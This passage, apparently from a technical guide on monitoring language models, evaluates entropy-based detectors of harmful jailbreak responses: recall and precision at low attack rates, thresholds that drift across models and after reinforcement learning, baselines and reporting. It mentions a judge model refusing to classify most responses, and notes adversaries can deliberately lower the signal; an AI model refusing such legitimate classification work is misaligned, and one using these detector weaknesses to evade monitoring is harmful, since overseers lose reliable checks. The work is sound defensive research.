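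The hypothetical detector is also rather good. If entropy follows normal distributions with equal variance, catching 40% of harmful answers at a 10% false-positive rate requires a Cohen's d of about 1.03. The highest value that Shen and colleagues found was 1.02, for Llama-3.1-8B, and that came mainly from comparing refusals with harmful answers. On undecided responses, the detector mostly has to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The closest published comparison without jailbreak wrapping used the weighted surprisal of Mistral's responses and unreliable keyword labels, and gave an AUROC of about 0.56. Under the same assumptions, a detector with that AUROC would catch only 14% of the harmful answers at the same false-positive rate.

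The table compares the two detectors and adds a case in which only 1% of the undecided responses are harmful, as might happen when most requests are harmless.

| Per 1,000 undecided responses | 10% harmful, 40% caught | 10% harmful, 14% caught | 1% harmful, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 104 | 103 |
| Harmful among the flagged | 40 (31%) | 14 (13%) | 4 (4%) |
| Harmful among the rest | 60 of 870 (6.9%) | 86 of 896 (9.6%) | 6 of 897 (0.7%) |

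In the middle column, the reviewers would do almost as well by choosing responses at random, which would give them about ten harmful ones.

Entropy is more useful when people review the responses or when there are too many for a judge model. Otherwise, a judge model can often read all 1,000, which would find far more harm than reading 130. A judge model also needs a backup for responses it refuses to classify. When Rubenbauer and colleagues tried Llama 3 8B as a judge of successful attacks, it refused to classify 33 of 50 responses.

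The sample of unflagged responses is the only way to learn how much the detector misses in actual use. Suppose a person reads 100 of the 870 and finds seven harmful ones. This suggests about 61 harmful responses among the 870, and since 40 were already found, recall would be about 40%. This estimate is rough, as the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 14%, and recall from 25% to 57%.

A person should read this sample because a judge model's false alarms can substantially inflate the estimated rate of harm when harm is rare. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly labels 5% of the others as harmful would label about 11% of the unflagged responses harmful when 6.9% actually are. The error matters less among the flagged responses, where harm is more common.

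### When attacks are rare

Precision falls as harm becomes rarer. If π is the share of harmful cases, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, precision is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In a test on Llama 3 8B with 50 attacks and 100 other prompts, the surprisal-based detector SENTRY had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1.00. It must therefore have flagged all 50 attacks and about 19 of the other prompts, a false-positive rate of about 19%.

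Suppose that only 1% of prompts are attacks and both rates stay the same. Among 10,000 prompts, SENTRY would flag all 100 attacks and 1,881 (19%) of the other 9,900 prompts. Precision would fall from 72% to about 5%, with about 19 false alarms for every attack.

Even this estimate is probably too favourable. The threshold was set so that a quarter of the harmless prompts exceed it. The overall rate was lower, at 19%, only because half of the other prompts were harmful requests that the model refused, and the refusals exceeded the threshold less often. In ordinary use nearly all the other prompts would be harmless, so 25% is a better guess. On the larger set of 2,000 prompts that Rubenbauer and colleagues tried, the same threshold would flag roughly half of the prompts that the model answered. The table gives the precision in each case, still with perfect recall.

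| Share of attacks | 19% of others flagged | 25% of others flagged | 50% of others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three, as in the test | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If 1% of prompts are attacks, a detector that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate of about 1% for half of its flags to be correct. A detector that catches 40% of attacks needs a rate of 0.4%. Calibrating to 0.4% by the ranking method takes at least 249 harmless responses, and with only 249 the threshold would be the highest entropy among them. With about 2,500 responses, ten would be at or above the threshold, which would give a much steadier estimate.

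### Why thresholds do not carry over

An entropy threshold in nats does not carry over from one model to another. In SENTRY's tests, the 75th percentile of scores for the same 50 harmless prompts ranged from 0.16 for the DeepSeek model to 0.29 for Falcon3. Using DeepSeek's threshold of 0.16 on Falcon3 would probably flag more than half of its harmless answers, which had an average score of 0.21. Models differ in how they phrase things and in how sharply their training concentrated probability. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average even for identical wording.

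The same model can change too. Biéchy and colleagues, drawing partly on earlier work, describe how reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for its outputs, sharpens output distributions and makes models overconfident. In the idealised formula that they use, the trained model's probability for a text is proportional to

P(text under the original model) × exp(R/β)

Here R is the text's reward, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. Suppose the original model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The table shows how training changes the entropy.

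| | Probability of the rewarded continuation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.69 nats |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 nats |
| β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 nats |
| β = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.09 nats |

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would flag this position in the original model but not after training with a β of 0.5 or less. If training lowers the entropy of all responses to a similar degree, a new threshold can restore the detector. If it lowers the entropy of harmful responses more than harmless ones, the difference between them shrinks and a new threshold won't help. An old threshold is especially unreliable after training that directly rewards low entropy, as Shen and colleagues' method does.

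A new system prompt, temperature or output format can also shift the scores. On a commercial interface, the provider may make changes without involving the developer. OpenAI does not guarantee that repeated requests with the same settings give the same output, and it plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which will make any thresholds for them obsolete.

Rerunning a fixed set of harmless prompts after every update is a simple way to notice a shift. If 1,000 undecided responses to these prompts should produce about 100 flags, a count below 80 or above 120 suggests that the false-positive rate has changed. This check requires no new labels as long as the responses are still harmless, but testing whether the detector still catches harmful answers requires a new labelled sample. An adversary may also lower the signal deliberately, so good results on ordinary traffic do not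 show that a detector will withstand attacks.

### Does entropy add anything to keywords and length?

The direct way to test whether entropy adds anything is to fit one model without it and another with it, then compare them on new data. Logistic regression is enough:

log-odds of harm = a + b × keyword match + c × ln(length) + d × response entropy

The simpler model leaves out the entropy term. The keyword term is zero for every undecided response, so on these responses the test compares length alone with length and entropy together. Running the test on all responses as well shows whether entropy helps only by recognising refusals that the keyword check already catches.

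A rule based on response length needs to be fitted separately for each model. Rubenbauer and colleagues considered using length to decide whether attacks had succeeded, but dropped the method because it worked on only some models. For Llama 3 8B, the median response length was 230, apparently in tokens, for jailbreak prompts and 27.5 for plain harmful requests. For Mistral, responses to jailbreak prompts were the shorter ones, with a median of 160.5 compared with 251. A length rule fitted to Llama would therefore be an unfairly weak comparison for entropy on Mistral.

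A comparison of the two fitted models should use the same false-positive rate for both and keep all the responses to a prompt together in either the fitting data or the test data. Suppose the test data contain 100 harmful answers. The model using length alone catches 35, and the model using length and entropy catches 42. The second model gains 12 answers that the first missed but loses five that the first caught. If entropy added nothing, these 17 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Seven extra detections in 100 would be worth having, but this test would be too small to confirm the improvement.

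The researcher can also compare harmful and harmless answers within narrow length bands. A difference that appears only when all lengths are pooled is probably due to length. Controlling for topic and jailbreak wrapping still requires the matched designs described earlier.

Developers who use a commercial API may also have moderation scores to compare entropy against. OpenAI's chat API, for example, can return them for the model's output in the same reply. These scores rate the content by category and don't depend on how predictable the text was. Where they are available, entropy should have to improve on length and moderation scores combined.

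### What a report must state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a result or repeat it:

- The model and its version, the system prompt, the decoding settings and whether reasoning was on.
- The groups in the comparison, with the number of prompts and responses in each. Harmless answers and refusals need separate counts.
- Whether the score came from the prompt or the response, whether it was entropy or surprisal, and which token positions it included.
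- The number of tokens visible at each position, the average hidden probability, and how the calculation treated it.
- Whether the calculation used probabilities from before or after any change in temperature.
- The full keyword list, how much of each response the check read, and the share of responses that it left undecided.
- The definition of harm, who or what applied it, and how often two labellers agreed.
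- The threshold and its direction, the responses used to choose it, and the separate responses used to test it.
- Recall at the stated false-positive rate, with uncertainty calculated by resampling whole prompts.
- Precision at the share of harmful responses expected in actual use.
- The results for length alone and for length with entropy, on the same responses.
- The number of unflagged responses that a person read, and how many of them were harmful.
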